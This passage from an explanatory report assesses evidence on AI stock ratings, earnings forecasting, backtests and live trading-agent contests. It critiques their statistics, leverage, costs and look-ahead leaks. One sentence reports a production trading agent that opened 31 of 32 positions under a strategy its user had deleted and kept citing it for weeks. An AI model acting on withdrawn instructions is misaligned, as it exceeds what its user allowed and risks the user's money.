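Even an alpha of 18.4 basis points a day may be too high. The portfolio gained 50% against the index's 26%, a lead of 9 to 11 basis points a day, depending on whether the days when technical interruptions stopped the ratings are counted. Alpha is so much larger than this lead because the factor model estimated the portfolio's beta at about 0.3. The model therefore attributes little of the portfolio's gain to the market's strong rise and counts the rest as alpha.

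Chen and Pu read the low beta as a sign that the AI picked defensive shares, but the companies it favoured included Nvidia and Broadcom, which usually swing more than the market. The betas of the 100 highest-rated and the 100 lowest-rated shares were both only about 0.4 when measured against the market alone. Two such large groups of big American companies can hardly both move less than half as much as the market they belong to.

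A mismatch in timing would explain the low beta. The portfolio's return for Tuesday runs from Tuesday's opening to Wednesday's opening, while Tuesday's return in the standard daily Fama-French factors runs from Monday's close to Tuesday's close. The two share only Tuesday's trading session. News that breaks on Tuesday night affects the portfolio's Tuesday return but the market's Wednesday return, so the regression misses the connection. If Chen and Pu used the standard factors, the true beta was probably 1 or higher and the alpha about half of what they report. The margin of error would shrink too, so it is hard to say whether the smaller alpha would still be significant.

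This problem has less effect on the comparison between the top 20 and the bottom 20, because the mismatch is present in both groups. Buying the top 20 and betting against the bottom 20 earned an alpha of 46.3 basis points a day in the regression table, with a t-statistic of 2.69. This is the paper's best evidence that the ratings contained some information, although it comes from the higher of the two sets of figures.

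The result also depends on a few companies. Broadcom was in the top 20 on 63% of days, Nvidia on 61% and Microsoft on 54%. The portfolio was weighted by company size, and the largest company in the index was worth 5 trillion dollars at its peak, about 330 times the median. When a very large company was in the top 20, it therefore determined most of that day's result. Many of the AI's other top picks, such as Vertiv, Arista and GE Vernova, sell equipment or power to data centres. A factor model that includes size, growth and momentum has no term for an AI building boom, so a model that ranked AI companies highly in 2025 could show alpha without any special insight into them.

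The test was also too short to measure the alpha precisely. The estimated alpha of 18.4 basis points a day (about 46% a year) has a t-statistic of 2.46, so its standard error is 7.5 basis points a day, or about 19% a year. The 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 83% a year. If the AI's true edge were 5% a year, which would be outstanding for a fund manager, a test this noisy would find a significant positive alpha only about one time in twenty, and the estimate would then be at least seven times too high. So even if the alpha is real, 46% a year is probably a large overestimate.

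Chen and Pu also tried ratings for longer periods. The weekly and monthly ratings had alphas of about 17 basis points a day, while the quarterly ratings had an alpha of 12, which was no longer statistically significant. The similar results add little confirmation, since the daily and weekly ratings had a correlation of 0.97. More days of data would add more, and Chen and Pu have said they will keep adding to their public dataset. *AI managed household portfolios* reports weaker results for commercial chatbots, whose portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.7% over six months but beat shares of similar style by only 0.6%, which was not statistically significant.

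### Explaining a price move and predicting one

Company earnings reports are a natural place to look for an AI advantage because they come with extensive commentary as well as numbers. After publishing results, executives usually hold a conference call with analysts, and a language model can read the transcript in seconds. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* (Koijen and Levy, 2026) measured how much of the share-price reaction a model can account for after reading what the company said.

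They ran the test live on nearly 2,000 announcements in late 2025, using three leading models. They measured forecasts by R², the share of the variation in price reactions that a forecast accounts for. The measure economists have used for decades, the earnings surprise (the difference between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts), explains about 8% of the variation. Adding a language model's reading of the full transcript raised this to 11–16%, and the best system reached almost 20%. Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves* gives a starting point of 5% and a best result of 17%, so the exact figures depend on the comparison, but the improvement is large either way.

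Much of the final gain came from letting the models learn from their mistakes. One method reviewed the model's past errors and rewrote its instructions. This cut the squared error by about 30% during training, but mainly by making the forecasts generally less optimistic. Another method compiled rules from individual successes and failures, which brought Claude Opus 4.5 to between 17% and 19%.

Koijen and Levy could read what the models had learned. The main lesson was to assume that share prices already reflected good news. A company with record profits and 20% growth should get a neutral forecast, because investors had expected as much. Only something shocking, such as a doubled outlook, justified a strong "up". One of the narrower rules was that shares will probably fall if a company that doesn't yet make a profit reports fast growth but hasn't reduced its losses.

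The lesson may explain why the agents in Wang's backtest, rta-bench-1, gained nothing from favouring companies with positive headlines. An agent that buys a good company on good news has not considered how much good news the price already reflected.

None of this shows that a model can make money from earnings reports. Koijen and Levy's systems explained same-day returns after reading the announcement. Even if a model reads a report and correctly answers "up 6%," nobody can still buy at the price from before the report. To profit, a trader would have to forecast the report before it came out, act on it faster than others, or find price reactions that were too small or too large and would later continue or reverse. Koijen and Levy's benchmark doesn't measure any of these abilities.

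An R² of 20% also leaves most of the movement unexplained. If price reactions typically vary by 8%, the best system's errors would still vary by about 7.2%. Koijen and Levy, together with the trading firm Optiver, have opened the benchmark to outside entries, and by mid-July 2026 it had more than 40 active submissions.

### Better research does not bring equally better forecasts

Many human analysts make a living forecasting company reports before they appear. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Investor's Last Exam*, tested eleven recent AI systems on this kind of work. Experienced investors and fund managers wrote 86 assignments, such as explaining whether a power company needs to borrow more, forecasting next quarter's revenue, or valuing a business. The systems worked from a database of 3.4 million document versions, each stamped with the time it became available, and could not see anything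 from after the assignment's cutoff.

GPT-6 Astra came first with 68.1 points out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 66.9. Astra scored 78.9 on gathering and reconciling evidence but only 52.5 on forecasting and modelling. One assignment was to forecast Tesla's deliveries, revenue and profit margin for the second quarter of 2026. Astra, Opus and Qwen 3.8 Max each earned all 50 points for the supporting analysis and none of the 50 for accuracy. Their calculations were consistent and clearly explained, but all three predicted too few deliveries, too little revenue and too high a margin.

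Better models write much better research, but their forecasts improve far less. When Jiang and colleagues counted only the points for predicting outcomes correctly, the large differences between the systems almost disappeared. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led on this measure with 40.3, and Astra had 37.7. Ling 3.0 Flash, the weakest at research, scored 42.6 overall, 25 points behind Astra, but trailed it by only 4 points on outcomes.

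Jiang and colleagues also turned some forecasts into simulated trades. If a system's forecast was above the analysts' estimate, the simulation bought the share, and if it was below, it bet against it. The position ended at the first close after the company had published the figure. For the period from March to August 2026, the results after costs were:

| System | Research score | Return |
|---|---|---|
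| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.4 | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.0 | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1 | 7.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.2 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.9 | 6.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 62.3 | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 54.6 | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.3 | 3.6% |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 42.6 | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 62.1 | 1.7% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that research skill and trading returns do not coincide. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.45, which suggests some relationship, but with ten systems a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

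All ten systems beat the 1.2% return from buying the share every time. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than ten independent successes, because every system traded the same events. The simulation covers only 20 assignments on 11 companies, and four of those assignments, with a fifth of the money, concerned a single McDonald's report. Jiang and colleagues also warn that the models may have picked up some of the outcomes in training, which the database cannot prevent. With so small a sample, the simulation is only a hint that forecasting company results might be profitable.

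Information from public pages still has a cost, in Grossman and Stiglitz's terms. A research assignment of this depth cost an average of $9.11 with Astra and $0.36 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At those rates, studying 1,000 companies every trading night would cost about $2.3 million a year with Astra and $90,000 with DeepSeek. A person with $10,000 to invest could not earn that back, but a fund with $1 billion easily could.

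### Thirty years of fund portfolios

The largest claim for AI and public data comes from a backtest. Ed deHaan and Suzie Noh of Stanford, their doctoral student Chanseok Lee, and Miao Liu of Boston College built what they call an AI analyst. It is a random forest rather than a language model, so it averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. According to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), they retrained it every year on all the data since 1980, using 170 public inputs such as accounting figures, analysts' forecasts and interest rates.

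The researchers used the actual holdings of 3,337 American share funds to test what would have happened if a fund manager had employed this analyst between 1990 and 2020. At the start of each quarter, the AI sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance, then replaced weak holdings with similar shares that it rated higher. If a holding was especially bad, it could put the money into an index fund instead. It had to keep the portfolio's basic character, including its risk and number of shares. At the end of the quarter, the researchers recorded the difference, reset the portfolio to the manager's actual holdings, and started again.

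*An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) reports that the fund managers had earned an average alpha of $2.8 million a quarter, and that the AI's changes added $17.1 million. The AI improved on 93% of managers over the life of their funds. It relied mostly on simple facts, such as a company's size and how much its shares trade, and combined them in complicated ways. DeHaan and his colleagues conclude that public information is expensive to use even when it is free to obtain, and that managers missed these gains because capturing them would have taken more staff and technology than seemed worthwhile.

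The experiment puts one investor with modern tools into a market of people without them. The random forest dates from 2001, so managers in the 1990s could not have used it, and they also lacked the computing power. Koijen and Levy call this technological look-ahead. It is hard to remove because even a model trained only on old data is a product of later technology. Prices in the 1990s reflected what investors could work out at the time, and they might have been quite different if even one large fund had been trading on a random forest. Noh told Walsh that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool.

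For the same reason, nobody can add up the gains across funds. Each fund's improved portfolio assumes that all the other funds kept their real holdings. If all 3,337 funds had sold the same weak shares at once, they would have needed buyers, and every dollar of improvement would have come from another investor.

Part of the improvement also came from doing less stock picking. McKenna (2025) reports in *This Stanford professor built a 'Terminator' AI fund manager* that the AI improved most portfolios by moving money from shares it rated poorly into index funds. When the researchers let it build portfolios by itself, it put an average of 42% into index funds. An active fund that trails the market can raise its alpha by holding more of the index, and an ordinary investor can do that without AI. Index funds don't explain all of the improvement, though, because their alpha is about zero and the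 AI's portfolios had a clearly positive one.

Trading costs are a further worry because the AI replaced about half of each portfolio every quarter. In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2026) measured how closely real American funds' trades follow machine-learning signals. They point out that such signals tend to fade quickly and to favour shares that are costly or difficult to trade.

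A simple programming mistake can also produce such a result. In 2023 a leading finance journal published a study in which machine learning picked mutual funds with an alpha of 2.4% a year after costs. According to Swedroe's *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds* and the investment adviser IFA, an independent team later overturned the finding. The profit came from a one-character coding error that let the model use future data. DeHaan and his colleagues found their own numbers so implausible that they spent a year looking for an error and found none. That is reassuring, but less so than a check by an outside team would be.

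*ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and a co-author, 2026) supports the idea that the hard part is combining public information, using a different kind of evidence. It treats each version of OpenAI's models from 2021 to 2025 as a summary of the public record up to its training cutoff. Twelve versions each rated the outlook for about 7,000 American companies. Higher ratings went with better returns over one month and with later upgrades by analysts, even after allowing for standard investment styles. In the pooled data, the models' edge was larger for companies with many analysts. If the edge came from investors ignoring some companies, it should have been largest for those with few analysts. Lehner and the co-author conclude that it comes from the difficulty of combining scattered text, which is most plentiful for well-known companies. The t-statistic of 6.02 is impressive, but it rests on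 only twelve dates, and shares with similar prospects tend to rise and fall together.

### When searching helps a forecast

Chen and Pu never ran their model without search, so their test doesn't show how much the web contributed. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) made that comparison, but with prediction markets instead of shares. It used 150 markets on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on yes-or-no questions about things such as election results, sports scores and economic figures. A contract's price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, forecast each question at five points between the market's opening and close, once with web search and once without, in both cases without being given the price.

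Lee and colleagues compared squared errors through a skill score,

$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{BS}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{BS}_{\text{market}}}$$

where BS is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A positive score means that the model beat the price. One day after opening, Claude with search scored +0.167, so its squared error was about 17% smaller than the market's. Three other models also beat the market at that point. One day before the close, Claude scored −0.829, and every model was far behind. In the early days few people had traded, and a good search could turn up facts that the price did not yet reflect. By the end the price had absorbed them.

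Search improved every model's overall score, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and moment. Its effect varied widely by subject. Search helped all ten models on economic figures and sports, but hurt seven on politics. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on political questions without search, scoring −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with it. Search helped five models and hurt five on questions about financial markets, where all ten did worse than the market price.

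Claude did best when it made four to seven queries and worse when it made thirteen or more, although it may have searched longer on harder questions. When Claude strongly disagreed with the market price, it was right about 81% of the time if the crowd was undecided (a price near 50%) and about 20% of the time if the crowd was nearly certain.

These figures may overstate the benefit of search. Lee and colleagues tried to keep later information out by restricting searches to pages from before the forecast date, but Jiang and colleagues found that such filters leak. In a version of *Investor's Last Exam* on the open web, 49 of Astra's 86 runs received material from after the cutoff. One query limited to pages from before 24 March 2026 returned a July article with the Tesla delivery figures that the model was supposed to forecast. In Lee and colleagues' data, search helped most on the last day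 before the close, when a leaked page would most likely contain the answer. Search without leaks should also help most then, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from leaks. Chen and Pu's searches cannot have this problem because they were live.

The median Kalshi market in the sample had seen about $35,000 of trading in total, while the median Russell 1000 company sees about $365 million a day. If reading the web helps most where few people have traded, large American shares are close to the worst place to try it, which makes Chen and Pu's result more surprising.

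### Why Chen and Pu found skill and rta-bench-1 did not

The two tests asked similar questions about large American companies and got opposite answers:

| | Chen and Pu | rta-bench-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Latest version of a leading model | Six small to mid-size models |
| Information | The model's own web searches | Market data and up to three headlines per company |
| Shares | About 1,000 | 56 |
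| Decisions | Every night | Every fifth trading day |
| Test | 158 days in a rising market | 91 runs over three different markets |
| Average alpha per year | 46% | −2.3% |
| 95% interval | 9% to 83% | −4.7% to 0.1% |

The evidence for the most obvious explanation, a stronger model, is mixed. In *Investor's Last Exam*, the best models were much better at research but only slightly better at forecasting outcomes. Chen and Pu's model was the best available in 2025, while rta-bench-1 included mid-size models from 2026, so the gap in ability may be smaller than those labels suggest.

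Trading only every fifth day probably isn't the explanation either, even though news goes stale within hours. Chen and Pu report that when they used the weekly ratings and held each set of picks for a week, the alpha was almost as large as with daily trading.

The number of shares the agent can choose from could matter more. Chen and Pu found alpha only near the top of a list of 1,000 shares, and the top 20 are 2% of that list. An agent that fills ten places from a list of 56 must pick almost a fifth of them. If the web reveals one or two exceptional opportunities a day, a short list will usually not contain them. However, the shares that most often made Chen and Pu's top 20 were giants such as Nvidia and Microsoft, the sort that a list of 56 large companies would include.

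The remaining possible explanations are the breadth of the search and chance. An agent with three headlines per company knows little that other traders don't, but one that can follow up a rumour, check a filing and compare several sources might know more. So far only a live test can measure this without leaks. Chance also matters because Chen and Pu's test was much less precise, with a standard error of about 19% a year, against about 7% for a single run of rta-bench-1 and much less for the average of all 91. Their test used one model and one portfolio rule in one rising market led by the companies the model picked, and their alpha probably includes ordinary market exposure.

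The return of 46% a year is most likely the result of luck, market exposure and a bet on AI companies, with perhaps a small real edge from searching the web. A fairly cheap experiment could separate these. Each night, the same model would answer the same questions about every company, but with web search for only a randomly chosen half of them. Any difference in returns between the two halves' top picks would then come from the web, because market conditions and the model's tendency to favor Nvidia would be the same for both.

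## How AI agents perform when they trade on their own

To make money from a forecast that a share will rise, a trader still has to decide how much to buy and when to sell, and has to cover the costs of every order. In Chen and Pu's test, the model only rated shares, and a fixed rule determined the trades. An agent that trades on its own makes all of these decisions. In most public tests on live markets, the typical agent has lost money or trailed an index.

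### One decision, from search to exit

*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that have to find their own information. At the start of each cycle, an agent receives only current prices and a list of its holdings. To learn more, it has to use tools that search the web, fetch financial news, look up past prices and do arithmetic. After each result, the model writes down its reasoning and then either calls another tool or decides to buy, sell or hold. If an order costs more than the cash in the account, the system rejects it and the agent has to reconsider. The next cycle starts with the new holdings.

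On 10 October 2025, for example, President Trump posted about "massive tariffs" on Chinese goods, and the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. An agent running DeepSeek V3.1 found the news through a search and concluded that companies less exposed to trade would hold up better. It cut technology shares from about 99% of its portfolio to 70%, bought shares in PepsiCo and an electricity company, and kept 17.3% in cash. According to Fan and colleagues, these changes spared it much of the fall.

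An agent that expects tariffs to hurt technology companies must still decide how many of its technology shares to sell and when to buy them back. Its forecast can also be wrong. Later that month, in the Chinese market, the same model accepted a report of a "structural slow bull" market without checking another source. It had moved money into energy and bank shares, and it missed much of a strong rise on 24 October.

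### Alpha Arena

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, run by the American startup Nof1. Its first season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency, have no expiry date and allow high leverage. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances as $12,231 for Qwen3-Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek and between $4,126 and $5,799 for the other four. Together, the six lost about 30% of their money.

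Reports differ on how much individual models lost. The balance ForkLog reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 implies a loss of 42%, while Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives 31%. GPT-5 came last in both reports, with a loss of about 60%.

The contest was a poor test of an agent that reads the web, because the models saw prices and order data but no news. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said the company had deliberately made the task difficult by giving the models only numerical data, since language models handle long series of numbers badly. The rules also allowed leverage of up to 20 times, at which a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out the money behind a position.

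Season 1.5 followed in late November 2025 and was closer to stock trading. Eight models traded tokens that track the prices of American technology companies, such as Tesla and Nvidia, and of the Nasdaq-100 index. Each model had four accounts of $10,000, each with different instructions. In one version the models had to keep strict limits on losses, and in another they could see how their rivals were doing. After about two weeks, six of the 32 accounts were in profit, and the combined $320,000 had shrunk by about a third, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor.

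Frequent trading probably caused part of the loss. Grok 4.20 had the best result, gaining 34.6% in the version where it could see its rivals' results. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. If each trade had been the size of the whole account and had cost 5 basis points, 158 trades would have cost about 8% of the account and 1,418 trades about half. Azhang told Bloomberg that the models were good at research but weighted information poorly, mistimed their trades and chose the wrong sizes.

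Neither season gave the models web search, but Season 2 is supposed to. SUI Group, a listed company that invested in Nof1, announced in May 2026 that Nof1 would develop its own models for it and give them web search and more time to reason. Sina reported on 27 November 2026 that the season had not started. If Nof1 changes the models and adds web search at the same time, it will be impossible to tell from a good result which change helped. Sina says Nof1 also plans comparisons that would vary only the information.

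### Live tests with news and web search

Other live tests have given agents news or web access. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Every day, each model received prices and summaries of recent news, and divided its money between cash and 15 large American shares and funds. All 21 made a profit, from 1.8% for a version of Qwen3 to 6.3% for GPT-4.1, with a median of 3.6%.

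Those profits are weak evidence of skill, because Yu and colleagues did not compare the models with an index or charge trading costs. To test whether the models' decisions depended on fresh information, they replayed those decisions several days late. A two-day delay improved the average return on shares by 0.03%, so what the models learned from the latest news about these companies had almost no value over two days.

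The same models also bet on Polymarket, a prediction market, where delays in getting information did hurt their returns. Even with fresh information, only four of the 21 made money there, and the median loss was 22%. On 13 October, for instance, most models switched to betting on a ceasefire in Ukraine after two hopeful headlines, but the price barely moved. More capable models did no better. The rank correlation between a model's rating as a chatbot and its return was 0.05 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket.

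AI-Trader comes closer to open web access because its agents ran their own searches. Six models traded Nasdaq-100 stocks from 1 October to 7 November 2025. MiniMax-M2 gained 9.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 8.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.1%, compared with 1.9% for QQQ, a fund that tracks the index. The other three did worse than QQQ. None of the six beat the index of large Chinese companies over the same weeks, and only one beat a cryptocurrency index in a separate two-week test.

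Luck could easily have produced MiniMax-M2's lead of almost eight points over QQQ in five weeks, especially since MiniMax-M2 was the best performer of six models. Its portfolio had an annual volatility of 25%, or about 8 points over 28 trading days, though some of that movement came from the market and would have affected QQQ too.

*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, University of Hong Kong, July 2026) compared ten models that traded currencies for six weeks. Qwen, Kimi and Seed did best, GLM and GPT roughly broke even, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude lost substantial amounts. Trading more often did not reliably bring higher returns.

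| Test | Market | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Cryptocurrency futures | 17 days | None | 2 of 6 made a profit |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | Tokens tracking US technology shares | About 2 weeks | None | 6 of 32 accounts made a profit |
| LiveTradeBench | Large US shares and funds | 50 trading days | None | 21 of 21 made a profit |
| LiveTradeBench | Polymarket | 50 trading days | None | 4 of 21 made a profit |
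| AI-Trader | Nasdaq-100 shares | 28 trading days | QQQ | 3 of 6 beat it |
| AI-Trader | Large Chinese shares | Same weeks | SSE 50 index | 0 of 6 beat it |
| AI-Trader | Cryptocurrencies | 2 weeks | CD5 index | 1 of 6 beat it |
| Hong Kong test | Currencies | 6 weeks | Break-even | 3 of 10 clearly ahead |

The winners change from test to test. Qwen3-Max won the first season of Alpha Arena but came fifth or sixth in all three AI-Trader markets, even though the two tests partly overlapped in time. MiniMax led AI-Trader in both share markets and then lost heavily in Hong Kong. The tests used different model versions and markets, so this does not prove the rankings are luck, but it gives no reason to think any of these models is a good trader in general.

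The blog Flat Circle compared 11 such contests. All 11 had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two, so a profitable winner is weak evidence of skill.

### Thousands of agents with their users' instructions

Short contests with a handful of models show little about what happens when ordinary people set up agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, from September 2026, covers two much larger groups of agents, each on a system built by the DX Research Group (DXRG), the laboratory that produced the study. On both systems, users wrote a strategy in words and set five sliders that controlled such things as risk and trading frequency.

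In the first group, 3,505 agents traded their users' real money, in the cryptocurrency ether, for 21 days in February and March 2026. They could buy 12 memecoins, which are tokens with no business behind them and prices that depend mostly on attention. All of the agents ran the same Qwen3 model, and each could buy, sell or wait about every five minutes. The median agent ended with 49% of its stake, and 16% of agents made a profit.

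That median is a weaker measure of the model's judgment than it seems, because the platform charged 2.3% on each purchase and each sale. An agent that moved its whole account in and out of a coin 15 times would have lost half of its money even if prices had never changed. The agents averaged about 86 actions each, though not all of these may have involved the whole account. The system also removed the weakest coin from time to time.

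As a group, the users lost a much smaller share of their money than the median user did. They deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92%. Some accounts must therefore have done far better than the typical one, and large accounts may have done better than small ones.

The second group ran from June to August 2026 and traded cryptocurrency futures at live prices, mostly with simulated money. Users created between 500 and 599 agents, with around 100 active at a time. Nearly all of the active agents used Qwen 3.7 Plus. DXRG compared them with human traders at the same exchange who had between $1,000 and $100,000. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, and the human traders on 50%. Over a week, 15% of the agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the human traders.

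The comparison covered only four days, and the agents bet on rising prices in 78% of their trades, compared with 60% for the human traders. If prices fell during those days, the agents would have done worse whichever coins they chose. The human traders also came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may leave out some of the least successful.

The agents still showed no trading edge over the longer period from 8 June to 26 July. They lost $217,000, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. They would probably have lost more in real trading, because the simulation filled every order at the current price, charged nothing for holding a position overnight, and let losing positions run for longer than the exchange would.

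The agents strongly favored coins that their screen displayed. It listed nine: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. These accounted for 46.5% of purchases and other new bets, compared with 8.9% if the agents had chosen at random. The agents traded the third-biggest gainer about 1.8 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was available to trade but not on the list. They also chased recent moves. On average, a coin had moved 1.4% in the direction of their bet in the four hours before they placed it, and moved 0.07% against them in the next four.

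Giving the agents more information did not help. Recommendations from a separate research agent had no measurable value in 120 cases, and neither did adding 770,000 tokens of background material, roughly the length of several books, to the model's input. The agents' own notes could even be harmful. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

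DXRG found no sign that a stronger model traded better. It gave Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen 3.7 the same 416 trading situations and measured how far each choice fell short of the best available outcome. The three models' average shortfalls were all between 263 and 264 basis points, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude cost $204 to run and the cheaper Qwen model cost $8. The comparison covered only seven days of replayed cryptocurrency data, so it does not show whether model quality matters for researching a company.

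### How much to bet

The Kelly rule, published by the Bell Labs scientist John Kelly in 1956, explains why the size of a bet can matter as much as the forecast. A percentage gain does not make up for an equal percentage loss. An account that gains 10% and then loses 10% ends at 99% of its starting value. With fivefold leverage, the same two moves become a gain of 50% and a loss of 50%, and the account ends at 75%.

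Suppose a strategy earns an average of $\mu$ per day above the cost of borrowing, with a variance of $\sigma^2$, and a trader holds $f$ times their own capital in it. The account's long-run growth per day is roughly

$$g(f) \approx f\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}f^2\sigma^2$$

The first term grows in proportion to the bet, while the second grows with its square, so at some point a larger bet reduces growth. The best size is

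$$f^* = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

If a strategy has an edge of 0.1% a day, or about 25% a year, and a volatility of 2% a day, the best leverage is 0.001 / 0.0004 = 2.5, and the account grows by about 0.125% a day. At a leverage of 5, the gain from the edge doubles to 0.5% a day, but volatility reduces growth by the same amount, so the account doesn't grow. At 6, the account shrinks by about 0.12% a day, even though the forecasts are just as good.

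The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the true edge, $\mu$. A trader who believes the edge is 0.2% when it is 0.1% will choose a leverage of 5 and earn nothing. Errors of that size are common. The 95% interval around Chen and Pu's estimate, for example, ran from 9% to 83% a year. Many traders therefore bet half the amount given by the formula, which keeps three quarters of the growth and halves the volatility.

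DXRG's second group of agents almost completely ignored volatility. The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the coin's price had been moving. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest, but the median leverage was 5 in every group, and the median position was larger in the most volatile group ($5,000) than in the calmest ($3,500). Under the Kelly rule, the position in the most volatile group should have been about 32 times smaller than in the calmest if the expected return was the same in both, and an agent with no edge should not have taken a position in either.

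The leverage of 5 applied to the money set aside for a single position, not to the agent's whole account. A fall in price of a little under 20% used up that money, and the system then closed the position by force, which traders call liquidation. This happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the wildest. Only 205 of the 6,400 positions were liquidated, but they accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades.

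Much of this came from how users had set up the agents. Each step on the risk slider added about 0.4 to the leverage, and when users named a figure in their instructions, the agents largely followed it. Agents that followed price trends and were set to the highest trading frequency held 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations.

Asking the model to be careful did not solve the problem. In 45% of new positions, the agent calculated how far the price could move before liquidation but then chose the same size as it would have otherwise. Those positions ended in liquidation more often than the rest (5.8% against 1.2%), probably because aggressive agents were more likely to do the calculation. A limit in the software that places the orders would be more reliable, since the model could not exceed it.

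People also struggle to choose bet sizes, even when they have information no real trader could get. Victor Haghani and James White of the investment firm Elm Wealth gave 118 young adults with financial training $50 each and let them see the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early. The players could bet for or against American shares and government bonds on 15 different days, and could use leverage. They gained an average of only 3.2%. About half lost money, and one in six lost everything.

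The players picked the right direction only 51.5% of the time, because it is hard to tell from the news how prices will respond. The Kelly rule stake for an even-money bet with those odds is 3% of the account, but many players bet far more. Five experienced traders played the same game, and all made money. They were right more often and saved their large bets for the days when the news gave them the most confidence. So an AI agent that found important news on the web before other traders would have an advantage, but it could still lose money by misjudging the market's response or betting too much.

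### When to sell

DXRG also concludes that its agents were bad at taking profits. Of the 6,400 positions, 43% were up at least 3% at some point within 24 hours of opening. Almost half of these ended in a loss, and only 13% kept at least half of the gain.

But a position's highest point is known only afterwards, and prices often rise 3% by chance. If a price moves at random, the chance that it touches a level at some point during the day is about twice the chance that it ends the day beyond it. Given the volatility in DXRG's six groups, the chance of touching a 3% gain averages about 42%, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. The agents' positions reached a 3% gain about as often as random ones would, so the agents were probably not finding good trades and then wasting them.

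Fixed exit rules would still have helped. The researchers calculated that automatically closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved results by an average of 39 basis points per position (95% interval 21 to 57). About 60% of that improvement would have come from avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the agents profitable. The best one still lost 9.5 basis points per position, a loss too small to distinguish from breaking even.

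Even a good rule can fail if the software does not carry it out. Over one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions went without their protective orders because the system had reached a limit on how many of these orders it could create. An agent may then treat an unprotected position as protected.

### What brokers let agents do

Brokers such as Robinhood now let ordinary customers use AI agents to trade shares with real money. Robinhood requires a separate account for the agent, which limits how much it can lose. Robinhood also notifies customers of trades, but the notifications are less useful if an agent makes around 100 trades a day, as Qwen did in Alpha Arena, because few people would check them all.

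Neither protection makes the agent a better trader. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) points out that most people who trade individual shares already lose money or trail the market. An agent that follows such a person's instructions may carry out the same bad strategy faster. Users of DXRG's first system who gave concrete instructions with numbers did profit about four times as often as was typical, but they may have been better traders to begin with.

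### Accounts that beat the index

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated account that gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The account, held at a broker, began with $100,000 of simulated money. The system combined two AI analysts, one for company news and one for the economy, with a portfolio of about ten shares that had recently risen.

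The AI analysts did not contribute to that result. The system had fixed rules that replaced an analyst whenever its answer was missing or unusable, and the account ran on those rules for the whole period. The rules amounted to a simple, risky momentum strategy. The account fell as much as 26.8% below its earlier peak, compared with 6.3% for the index fund, and had a lower Sharpe ratio than the fund.

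Jia and colleagues then replayed the period with the AI analysts switched on. Three versions of the system, one of them without any AI, gained between 55.5% and 58.7%. The version that let the AI decide how much cash to hold gained the most, but the AI chose 5% almost every day, and a rule that always held 5% did about as well. Replays can also overstate real returns, as the original replay beat the real account by 25.8 percentage points over the same dates.

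Agents have done better on narrower tasks. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models company filings, transcripts, analysts' forecasts and up to ten web searches, and asks them to predict earnings. For the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT got the direction right 68% of the time, the best result so far, according to ThinkAdvisor. But a correct earnings forecast may not lead to a trading profit, because the share price may already reflect it.

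Public tests could also miss the best agents. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the agents in these contests lack a large hedge fund's private research and efficient order systems, and should do better with them. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has not seen a lasting edge in any of the trading bots he follows. But he expects the first people to build a bot with one to keep quiet, since they would make more money by trading with it than by publicizing it.

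## What professional trading machines earn and what they rely on

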